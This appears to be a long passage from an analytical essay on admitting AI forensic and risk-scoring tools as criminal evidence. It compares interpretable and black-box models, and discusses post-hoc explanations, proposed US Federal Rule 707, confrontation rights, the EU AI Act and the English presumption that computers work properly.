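To test a black-box tool, the defence needs the software, an expert and time, and many defendants have none of these. Garrett and Rudin propose that police and prosecutors use interpretable models instead, so that a lawyer can follow the calculation herself. Garrett is a law professor and Rudin a computer scientist who develops such models, which gives her a professional stake in the answer. Their argument has roughly four steps:

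1. Defendants are entitled to understand and contest the evidence against them.
2. Post-hoc explanations do not let them do so.
3. Interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes.
4. So the government should have to justify using a black box.

The US Constitution requires prosecutors to hand over evidence that could help the defence, and it gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them and to have a competent lawyer. Garrett and Rudin argue that a lawyer can't use these rights properly if even the prosecution's expert doesn't know how the software reached its result.

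In Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026), Garrett says that "you cannot possibly protect someone's due process rights" when the government relies on black-box AI. Due process requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before it takes away their life, liberty or property, and in his view it gives no notice when it uses a black box.

His example is Francisco Arteaga, who spent nearly four years in jail before trial while he fought for information about the face search. Arteaga's case is a good argument for prompt disclosure but a weaker one for interpretable models, because most of what his lawyer asked for would have been just as useful whatever kind of model the police had used.

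Garrett also describes the government's choice as one between "interpretable, well-tested AI" and black-box AI "of uncertain reliability". That leaves out well-tested black boxes and untested interpretable models. But in *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, Garrett, Carriquiry and colleagues told the US National Institute of Justice that AI models must be independently tested as well as interpretable.

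The research on faithfulness largely supports the second step. Garrett and Rudin add that explanations tend to be wrong in borderline cases, where a court most needs them to be right, and that even a wrong explanation can lend authority to a black box.

### Recomputing a score by hand

Garrett and Rudin reproduce a formula that New Mexico used to score the risk that a defendant would commit a new crime if released before trial. The formula comes from the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in Yacoby and colleagues' study of judges. The table applies it to an invented 24-year-old defendant.

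| Fact | Points in the formula | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Charge pending at the time of the offence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for more | 1 | 1 |
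| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **13 at most** | **7** | **4** |

His lawyer discovers that a court had dismissed the pending charge a month before the alleged offence. She crosses out the 3 points for it and tells the judge that the score should be 4, not 7. Anyone in the courtroom can check her sum, and even a lawyer with seven minutes for the client could do it. A similar record-keeping mistake occurred in *Herring v. United States*, a 2009 Supreme Court case, in which police arrested a man on a warrant that was no longer in force but still appeared in their database months later.

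Now suppose that a complicated model had given the same man a 7, and that the prosecution supplied a feature attribution:

4.0 (average score) + 1.8 (pending charge) + 0.9 (earlier incarceration) + 0.3 (everything else) = 7.0

The lawyer could still spot the wrong input, because the pending charge is on the list, but she couldn't state the corrected score. Subtracting the charge's credit of 1.8 gives 5.2. However, removing a feature can change a score by more or less than its credit, as in the first bullet example, so the model's actual score without the charge might be 4 or 6.

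A laboratory could give her the right answer in seconds by rerunning the model. The main advantage of the points table is that she can get the answer without asking the laboratory.

A readable score also helps a judge take account of facts that the tool leaves out. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) gives the example of a defendant who has joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who knows how many points the tool gives for age or criminal history can decide how much weight to give the programme in comparison.

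### COMPAS and a short list of rules

The best evidence for the third step comes from research on predicting new crimes. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk from 1 to 10, and its maker has kept the full formula secret. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, compared COMPAS with rule lists (short chains of if-then statements). The earlier example, which predicts a new arrest from age, sex and number of prior crimes, came from this research.

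The program that writes the lists, CORELS, searches for the one that minimises:

share of wrong predictions + 0.005 × number of rules

An extra rule has to correct at least one prediction in 200 to be included in a list. The researchers divided records from Florida into ten parts and tested the lists on each part after training them on the other nine. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

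The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by nearly two percentage points from one part of the data to another, so the two were about equally accurate. Garrett and Rudin also cite a 2018 study in which a model using only two facts about each person matched COMPAS, which may use up to 137.

This result clearly favours simple models, but both tools' predictions were wrong for one person in three. Garrett and Rudin suggest that simple models do so well at this task because, when chance strongly affects an outcome, many models are about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

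The same theory gives less reason for confidence in simple models for forensic comparison. Whether a man is arrested in the next two years depends on many things that nobody has recorded, but chance plays a much smaller part in whether two clear photographs show the same man. A complex model may therefore be able to extract more information from the photographs than a simple one can.

The secrecy of COMPAS did cause problems. Its guide for practitioners printed an equation in which the risk score for violence changed in a straight line with age, but data from Florida suggested a curve. The company replied that the equation was only an informal description. Rudin and colleagues say this lack of transparency led the news organisation ProPublica to make mistakes in its analysis of racial bias in COMPAS. Few defence lawyers would have time to analyse the system more accurately.

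### Faces, bullets, sound and DNA

The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024) states that "nothing will be lost in performance" if regulators require transparency. Garrett, who directs the centre, is more careful in his article with Rudin. They say that most modern methods are about equally accurate for tabular data, such as ages and counts of convictions. For raw data, such as images and sound, they accept that neural networks are currently the best technique, although some networks can show part of their working.

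Their main example is a 2019 model that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, known as prototypes. It could show that it had called a bird a red-bellied woodpecker because of its red cap, and it was as accurate as black-box models. However, *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* points out that a model of this kind can recognise only the classes it was trained on. A face matcher has to compare people it has never seen.

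That 2025 paper describes a face matcher designed for the purpose. It cuts each photograph into overlapping square patches, and a neural network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers. It then compares every patch in photograph A with every patch in photograph B:

score = Σ Σ (patch i of A · patch j of B) / scaling factor

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. With five large patches there are 25 comparisons, which together make up the whole score. Nobody has to choose reference data or an explanation method.

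The best version of the interpretable model averaged 95.69% accuracy over seven test sets, compared with 95.28% for the best standard model. Versions with smaller patches, which show more detail, scored between 94.99% and 95.20%. Any trade-off between accuracy and this kind of interpretability is small.

But this interpretability is limited, because the 512 numbers for each patch still come from a network with about 65 million parameters. An expert could testify that the patches around the eyes added a certain amount to the score, but she couldn't explain why their numbers were similar. She couldn't even assume that the model had compared eyes with eyes, because on one test set of paired photographs showing the same person in different poses, only 20.3% of small patches were most similar to the patch in the same position.

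If one patch of the photograph was in shadow, a defence expert with the numbers could recalculate the score without that patch, but she couldn't work out what a clear photograph would have scored. The lawyer with the points table could state the corrected total.

The tests also compared pairs of photographs instead of searching a large police database. On the set with the most varied lighting, the new interpretable model was right only 84.55% of the time, about the same as the standard model's 84.50%.

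*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) is about editing prototype-based models in real time. This could help a laboratory remove a bad prototype, but defence counsel would then have to ask which version of the model produced the result. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) develops formal explanations for several kinds of prototype model, which suggests that even these models may need more explanation than a picture of the matching parts.

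Bullet comparison looks more promising. Hare and colleagues' random forest uses a handful of measured features, which are tabular data, and Rethwisch and Hofmann's display already lets examiners inspect the earlier stages. Researchers could test Garrett and Rudin's claim directly by replacing the forest's 300 trees with a points table or a rule list and testing both models on the same bullets. Some forensic research is moving away from interpretable models, however. *Deep Learning for Forensic Identification of Source* (2025) applies neural networks to the question of whether two items share a source.

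Garrett and Rudin offer no interpretable alternative for gunshot detection, and they say that neural networks perform best on some kinds of data, including sound.

For DNA mixtures, Garrett and Rudin point to LRmix Studio, a free program with public code. But public code can still be hard to follow, and they do not compare the program's accuracy with that of commercial software.

Their DNA examples are better evidence against secrecy. For more than 15 years, the FBI used statistics for DNA database matches that contained simple mathematical errors. Outsiders could not detect the errors because the FBI had not published the figures.

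### When the black box is more accurate

A well-tested black box may deserve more trust than a less accurate model that everyone can read. In the invented robbery case, the software matched about 10 innocent people. An interpretable face matcher that made false matches ten times as often would match about 100, and lawyers and examiners would have to catch 90 of those mistakes to equal the black box. People in the used-car experiment rejected only 37.7% of wrong advice when they had explanations. An interpretable model might help people catch more mistakes than that, but 90% is a lot to expect.

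Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, reply that black boxes perform "predictably worse" in the criminal system because criminal records are full of mistakes, which a black box hides. Virginia's sentencing commission, for example, found that the defendant's gender was missing from 45% of the cases it examined, and the value of the stolen items from 68% of larceny cases.

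An invented calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that 10% of records contain a mistake, and that a black box is right 90% of the time with good records and 60% with bad ones. An interpretable model is slightly weaker, at 89% and 60%, but lets defence counsel find and correct half of the bad records:

black box: 0.90 × 90 + 0.10 × 60 = 87.0%

interpretable model: 0.95 × 89 + 0.05 × 60 = 87.6%

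The weaker model ends up more accurate, but only because counsel finds the mistakes. If she found none, it would be right 86.1% of the time. The argument is persuasive for risk scores, since a defendant knows his own age and record. It is much less persuasive for face recognition, where the main input is a photograph that the defence can examine whichever model the police use.

Garrett and Rudin would still let the government use a black box with post-hoc explanations if it met a high burden of showing why an interpretable model could not be used. Putting this burden on the government seems fair, since it chooses the tool and has the resources to compare it with interpretable models. The rule would probably have a large effect on risk scores. Its effect on face recognition would depend on whether models like the one with patches perform as well as the best black boxes in realistic police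 searches.

### Human examiners are black boxes too

Courts already accept evidence from firearms and face examiners who can't fully report how they reached a conclusion. It may therefore seem unfair to exclude software that is more accurate than those examiners because nobody can tell how it reaches its results.

Rudin and colleagues accept that a human decision-maker is also a black box. They argue that in decisions such as bail, judges who decide without data are more biased and inconsistent than a statistical tool, and that a readable score gives judges a useful starting point. This is a good reason to prefer a readable tool to an unaided judge, but it doesn't show whether a readable tool is better than a more accurate black box.

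For forensic comparison, the fairest approach is to give the examiner and the software the same test cases and count the mistakes each makes. Cross-examination can reveal some human errors, for instance by showing that the examiner knew the police had already arrested the defendant, but it can't reveal reasons for her conclusion that she isn't aware of.

Software has an advantage over a human examiner because a defence expert can run it on thousands of cases, change one thing at a time, and repeat the test next year on the same version. That advantage disappears if the company won't let the expert run the program. The jury may then be better off with the examiner, who at least has to answer questions.

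### Whether disclosure would deter developers

Companies might not build forensic tools if competitors can copy them. R Street's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* answers a newspaper article that made this argument about risk scores. The think tank opposes transparency rules for every AI product, but it argues that a government may set conditions for what it buys, like any other customer, and has constitutional duties that ordinary firms do not. It accepts that open tools would probably cost more at first, because the government would buy them outright instead of renting them.

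Garrett and Rudin add that the government shouldn't pay for secrecy if the secret product works no better. A company can protect its work with a patent as well as with the protective orders that courts use in secrecy disputes. A patent can stop competitors from using a published method. By 2020, the maker of COMPAS was trying to publish its model under a patent.

These are good answers for risk scores, many of which a person can calculate by hand. DNA mixture software is far more expensive to develop, and a state that insisted on an interpretable version might find no company willing to build one. The state would then have to pay for the research or justify using a black box.

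### Bad data and misreadings

A readable model can still be wrong. In the Florida data, both the rule lists and COMPAS falsely predicted new crimes much more often for Black people than for white people, so replacing COMPAS with a rule list would have left that gap in place. With a rule list, though, a lawyer could have seen that the prediction depended on prior crimes, and argued that heavier policing had given her client a longer record. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using the short rule, but say people can criticise it because they can see what it does.

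Some mistakes would remain invisible even with an interpretable model. If someone mislabels a set of bullet scans, a points table will correctly add up the features of the wrong bullet. Defence counsel can check an input such as a pending charge against court records, but to check a bullet-scan correlation of 0.8 she needs the scans, and perhaps the bullets.

People can also misread a simple model, as the judges did when they mistook hypothetical changes to a risk score's inputs for facts about the defendant. Garrett and Rudin point out that the New Mexico formula leaves out the crime for which police have just arrested the defendant, although a judge might expect that crime to matter most. A judge who assumes the score covers it could give too little scrutiny to a man charged with a serious assault. Even a judge who knows about the omission could overcorrect and give a minor theft too much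 weight.

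## Ruling on whether the evidence comes in

The police or the laboratory have already chosen the AI tool by the time a judge hears about its result. The judge can admit the result, exclude it, or admit it with limits. To decide, the judge must work out whether the result needs expert testimony to support it, whether the method is reliable, whether people applied it reliably, whether the defence can contest the result, and what the jury should be told. An explanation helps answer some of these questions but is almost no help with others.

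### Whether the output needs an expert

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- (a) her specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder;
- (b) her testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) it comes from reliable principles and methods; and
- (d) her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

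"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be, not how accurate the tool must be. A face matcher that is right 55% of the time is right more often than not, but no judge should call it reliable, even if she is certain of that figure.

DNA and bullet results usually reach the jury through an analyst, so Rule 702 already covers the software she relied on. The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a face recognition result offered by someone who "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works. Under the authentication rules, that witness would have to show that the output came from the system, which is much easier than showing that the output is likely to be right.

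An explanation could make this gap worse. Suppose an officer reads out a program's written reasons, such as a similar nose and jaw. These sound like things any layperson could observe, so the judge might admit them without an expert. She should consider the underlying claim that two photographs show the same person, however plainly the reasons are worded.

### Proposed Rule 707

The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. A party offering a machine's output without an expert would have to satisfy the same four requirements if that output would count as expert opinion coming from a person. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026.

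The committee received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought "machine-generated evidence" covered far too much. Others feared the rule would let parties put AI evidence before a jury without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported.

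The Justice Department set out its objections to Rule 707 in a letter of February 2026, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published with the papers for its May meeting. Its main argument was that Rule 702 already applies if an output needs an expert, and Rule 707 would not apply if it doesn't. The department also feared that lawyers would use the new rule to attack security footage, door-entry logs and data copied from phones, all of which courts routinely admit without an expert. It saw few or no concrete examples of the existing rules failing.

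Nicole Owens, who heads the federal defender service in Idaho, told the committee that the failures were happening at trial, where judges often rule without a written opinion and no appeal follows. She wrote that case agents and other police witnesses introduce the results of pattern matching and audio enhancement although they did not test the systems and cannot explain them. If no witness offers an expert opinion, Rule 702 may never apply.

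Owens answers the dilemma better, because a party can offer an output that needs an expert without calling one. A judge could exclude the output as specialised opinion from a lay witness, but only if she recognises it as opinion and someone objects. The department is right that nobody had shown how often this happens. Owens gave no figures, and the committee's survey of federal judges asked about deepfakes (convincing AI forgeries), which are a separate problem.

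On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it yet. The new version refers to "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side. An expert must also show the judge that the system is reliable, except in "exceptional circumstances" where other proof, such as convincing validation tests, is enough. The committee had considered a stricter version under which an expert would also have to face cross-examination at trial. That version would be better for criminal cases, because under the one the committee preferred, an expert could satisfy the judge before trial and the jury could then receive the result with nobody to question about it.

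In early June the Standing Committee, which supervises the work, also took no action on the rule, leaving it for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had reported in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The drafters planned a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October, according to Lexvisio (2026). That autumn, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Judges therefore cannot cite Rule 707 as law, but it is a useful guide to the questions a careful judge would ask.

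### Treating AI output as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes another way to close the gap: extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Under the federal rules, only a person can make one. In his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out.

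This would make AI output inadmissible by default, and the prosecution would have to find an exception that it fitted. The existing exceptions include a residual one for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, and a judge applying it could consider error rates.

The committee had doubted that hearsay law was suitable, because its usual remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. That objection is fair if the aim is to bring the speaker to court, but weaker against Bellin's proposal, since many hearsay exceptions apply when the speaker is absent. A larger worry is that judges have long experience of deciding when to trust a dying man's words or a company's ledger, but much less of deciding when to trust a likelihood ratio. For a forensic tool, they would probably end up asking the Rule 702 questions anyway.

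### Whether the method is reliable

In *Daubert* (1993), its leading case on expert evidence, the US Supreme Court listed factors a judge may consider: whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether scientists in the field accept it. A judge could assess all of these without knowing why the software gave a particular defendant their score.

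Under the committee's draft note to Rule 707, the judge should in most cases find that a system's reliability has not been established if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The note makes an exception where an expert can describe how the developers trained the system and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

In practice the exception matters more than the rule, because nobody can trace a large neural network's calculation. The committee asks for an account of how the method leads to a *reliable* conclusion. A saliency map, which shows the areas that raised a face-match score, gives no such account, but a prosecutor who read the note too quickly might offer one as an explanation of the process.

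Developers train a typical forensic model and then release a fixed version. People can't follow that version because it contains too many numbers, but an expert can rerun it next year. The note also wrongly blames the problem on machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves. The Justice Department makes a similar mistake when it writes that machine-learning outputs can never be replicated perfectly because the machine keeps learning. A judge who believed this might excuse a laboratory from a test it could easily do.

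Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, and whether outside evaluators have had access to it. The Justice Department objects that independent validation is "meaningless" in forensic science because it does not test the software with a particular laboratory's equipment, staff and procedures. This is a good reason to require the laboratory's own tests but a poor reason to rule out anyone else's, since a program that fails when a university tests it may have a fault that the laboratory ran too few tests to reveal. A defence expert could also run her tests in the laboratory.

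At this step, then, an explanation can count against a tool, as with the model that detected snow, but hardly ever for it.

### Whether people applied it reliably

A validated tool can still give a worthless result if someone gives it a bad photograph. Rule 702(d) requires the judge to consider whether the tool was reliably applied to the facts of the case, and explanations are most useful here. If an explanation points to a shadow on the face, or to the assumed number of contributors to a DNA mixture, the judge can ask the laboratory to rerun the analysis or justify the assumption before she rules.

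An explanation would not reveal a mistake like the mislabelled bullet scans, so the judge needs records to rule one out. The draft note suggests asking what the system keeps and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output.

The Justice Department warns that people and software often produce a result together, and that it is sometimes impossible to tell afterwards what each contributed. In a face search, for example, an officer picks one candidate from the software's list. A court can still see who did what if the police kept the list, the probe photo and the officer's notes. If they threw those away, the judge has one more reason to doubt the result.

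### Whether the right to confront witnesses reaches software

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution gives a defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. In general, the prosecution can't use an absent person's testimonial statement (roughly, one made to serve as evidence) unless the defence has had a chance to cross-examine that person. Whether a program can be a witness is disputed.

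Federal appeal courts have generally held that a machine cannot be a witness whom the defendant has a right to confront, because its own output is not a person's statement. New York's highest court took a similar view of the DNA program TrueAllele in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The defendant argued that he was entitled to the source code because the program was, in effect, his accuser. The court disagreed, noting that his lawyer had been able to cross-examine Mark Perlin, the program's co-creator.

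On the other side, Roth and other scholars argue that a program which concludes that a man's DNA is in a stain has the same role as an accusing witness, and that he should have the right to test the accusation even though it comes from a machine. Confrontation could mean access to the program, its earlier outputs and its known errors, rather than putting software on the stand.

This seems right about what the defence needs, though it is harder to reconcile with a constitutional text about "witnesses". In *Wakefield* the developer testified. Cross-examining a laboratory technician instead would have achieved much less.

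In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not tell the jury about an absent analyst's testimonial findings as the basis for his own opinion. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such findings without mentioning them to the jury, and most appear to say no. The defence may therefore be able to insist on questioning an absent analyst who decided that four people contributed to a DNA mixture, even where it has no right to confront the program that used that number.

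A post-hoc explanation is a poor substitute for either kind of confrontation. Cross-examination works because the lawyer picks each question after hearing the last answer, but an explanation is fixed in advance, usually by the other side. Rerunning the program with one input changed is a much better substitute.

Owens supports Rule 707 because, she argues, a reliability hearing protects the practical value of cross-examination when the only available witness can't say how the system weighed its inputs. Her argument does not rest on the Confrontation Clause, so it holds however the constitutional dispute is resolved.

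### Fair trials under the European Convention

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, including adequate time and facilities to prepare a defence and the right to examine prosecution witnesses. The European Court of Human Rights leaves admissibility rules mainly to each country and asks whether the proceedings as a whole were fair, including whether the defendant had a real chance to challenge the evidence.

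The court applied this to electronic evidence in *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, relying heavily on data indicating that he had used a messaging app called ByLock. He did not receive the raw data, and the Turkish courts did not properly address his request for an independent examination. The European court found a violation of Article 6.

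The reasoning in the case applies well to black-box models, although the case did not involve one. A defendant who receives a saliency map with no means of checking it is in much the same position as one who receives the state's summary of a database. Article 6 does not entitle him to any particular kind of explanation, and an explanation will not make a trial fair if the court refuses him the material behind it without good reason.

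### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates companies and authorities that supply or use AI. A breach does not by itself make a result inadmissible, because the Act is not a law of evidence. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from surveillance footage, and systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. Whether DNA mixture software belongs in the second category is open to argument.

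Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. They must come with instructions that describe their accuracy, the known conditions that affect it and, where applicable, their capacity to provide information that helps explain an output. Article 13 has no general exception for the police. The supplier owes this information to the user, here the police force, and not to the defendant, so defence counsel should ask for the instructions through disclosure. The accuracy figures in them will probably help her more than any explanation the system can generate.

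Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override it. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt law enforcement from this rule where they consider it disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, two officers comparing the same photographs may make the same mistake, because the software selects people who resemble the suspect.

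Article 86 comes closest to a right to an explanation. A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the user for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Other EU or national law can restrict this right, which matters most in policing. The right also concerns the decision, such as an arrest, more than the model's calculation. A police force might comply by stating that a face search produced a lead and that an officer and a witness then confirmed it. The defence would then know that AI was involved, which is valuable, but not how often the software is wrong.

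As adopted, the EU AI Act made Articles 13, 14 and 86 apply from 2 August 2026, but allowed until August 2030 for many systems that public authorities already use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, including Articles 13 and 14, until as late as December 2027 for systems of this kind. The proposal did not name Article 86, but that article depends on a system's classification as high-risk. Counsel who wants to rely on any of these articles in a current case should first confirm that it applies to the tool.

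### The English presumption about computers

In England and Wales, the judge presumes under the common law that a computer was working properly unless there is some evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required the party relying on a computer record to show that the machine had been operating properly, but Parliament repealed that section.

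In the Post Office scandal, prosecutors relied on figures from Horizon, a faulty accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. Defendants who suspected a bug had to point to some evidence of it, but the Post Office and its supplier held the records. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. Until Parliament or the courts replace it, a defendant has to raise a doubt about the software before the prosecution needs to prove that it worked.

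The presumption that a computer was working properly does not excuse an expert from showing that her method is reliable, because a program can run exactly as its developers intended and still use an unsound method. English judges can also exclude prosecution evidence that would make the trial unfair.

An explanation would do little to rebut the presumption that a computer was working correctly. A faithful explanation of a Horizon shortfall might have listed the entries that produced it without revealing that a bug had created one of them.

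### Ruling on the explanation separately

A judge can admit a match without admitting the explanation that comes with it. The explanation is separate technical evidence with its own method, settings and possible errors, so an expert who relies on it in federal court should have to show that it also satisfies Rule 702. For example, even if the Shapley formula is sound, the reference data could be wrong for the question before the jury.

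The prosecution may try to avoid this by calling a saliency map an illustrative aid. Since December 2024, federal Rule 107 has let parties use such aids to help jurors understand other evidence, though the aids normally stay out of the jury room. A diagram of how face recognition works in general is an aid, but a map meant to show why the software chose this defendant is offered to prove a fact, so the judge should treat it as evidence.

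A judge can also exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. An explanation that nobody has checked against the model's behaviour is a strong candidate for exclusion, because in several experiments explanations did not make readers any better at rejecting wrong results.

If the result goes to the jury, the draft note to Rule 707 suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. The warning is true but vague, and jurors might apply it equally to a DNA result that clears the defendant. A direction tied to the evidence would be better. For example, the judge could remind jurors that the software wrongly matched 3 of 30 test photographs as dark as the one in this case, or that about ten innocent people in the database would be expected to match.

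The experiment on explaining likelihood ratios suggests that even a good direction may not work, so a judge should not admit a tool with an unknown error rate in the hope that a direction will make up for it.

### Excluding black boxes altogether

Judge Meltzer would keep black-box evidence out of criminal trials, and there is a serious case for doing so. The state chooses the tool, and the defendant may lose his liberty. A reliability test protects him only if his lawyer has the means to contest the tool's reliability, and many lawyers don't. A complete ban protects every defendant, including those whose lawyers never spot the problem. Like the proposed right to an interpretable model, it would also give companies a strong reason to build models that people can understand.

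One argument for admitting validated tools is that the evidence replacing them may be less reliable. If a court excludes DNA mixture software, the jury may instead hear an analyst's judgement of the same mixture, or an eyewitness. Both can be wrong more often than the software, and neither comes with an error rate for the conditions of the case. Exclusion could also hurt innocent defendants, unless the rule barred only the prosecution from using the software.

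A flat rule would also have to define which tools it covers. The Justice Department's letter mentions cameras that use AI to steady the picture. No juror can follow the software inside such a camera, but few people would want to exclude a video of a robbery because the camera used AI. A judge would have to separate tools that record an event from tools that draw a conclusion about it, but some enhancement software does both.

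On balance, the argument for admitting validated tools is stronger, provided that "validated" means tested under conditions like those of the case, with enough trials to support the claimed error rate, and that the defence can run the software itself. Many current tools would not meet these conditions, so in the short term the two positions would often lead to the same ruling. They differ when a tool does meet them, and excluding that tool would deprive the jury of good evidence merely because nobody can describe the calculation.

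Under either position, a post-hoc explanation cannot make a tool's evidence admissible. A ban on black-box tools would still apply, because the explanation only approximately describes the model, which remains a black box. If the rule instead requires validation, admissibility depends on the tool's test results.

### Questions for the party relying on an explanation

1. What exactly does this explanation claim, and which disputed issue does it help the jury to decide?
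2. Who chose the method, the settings and the reference data, and had they already seen the result?
3. What did other reasonable methods or settings show?
4. When you changed the feature that the explanation picks out and ran the real tool again, what happened?
5. Do the explanations look any different when the tool is wrong?
6. How often is the tool wrong in conditions like these, and how many tests support that figure?
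7. Can the defence run the same version of the tool and the explanation method, without telling you what it is testing?
8. If I admit the result and the test figures but exclude the explanation, what will the jury be unable to understand?
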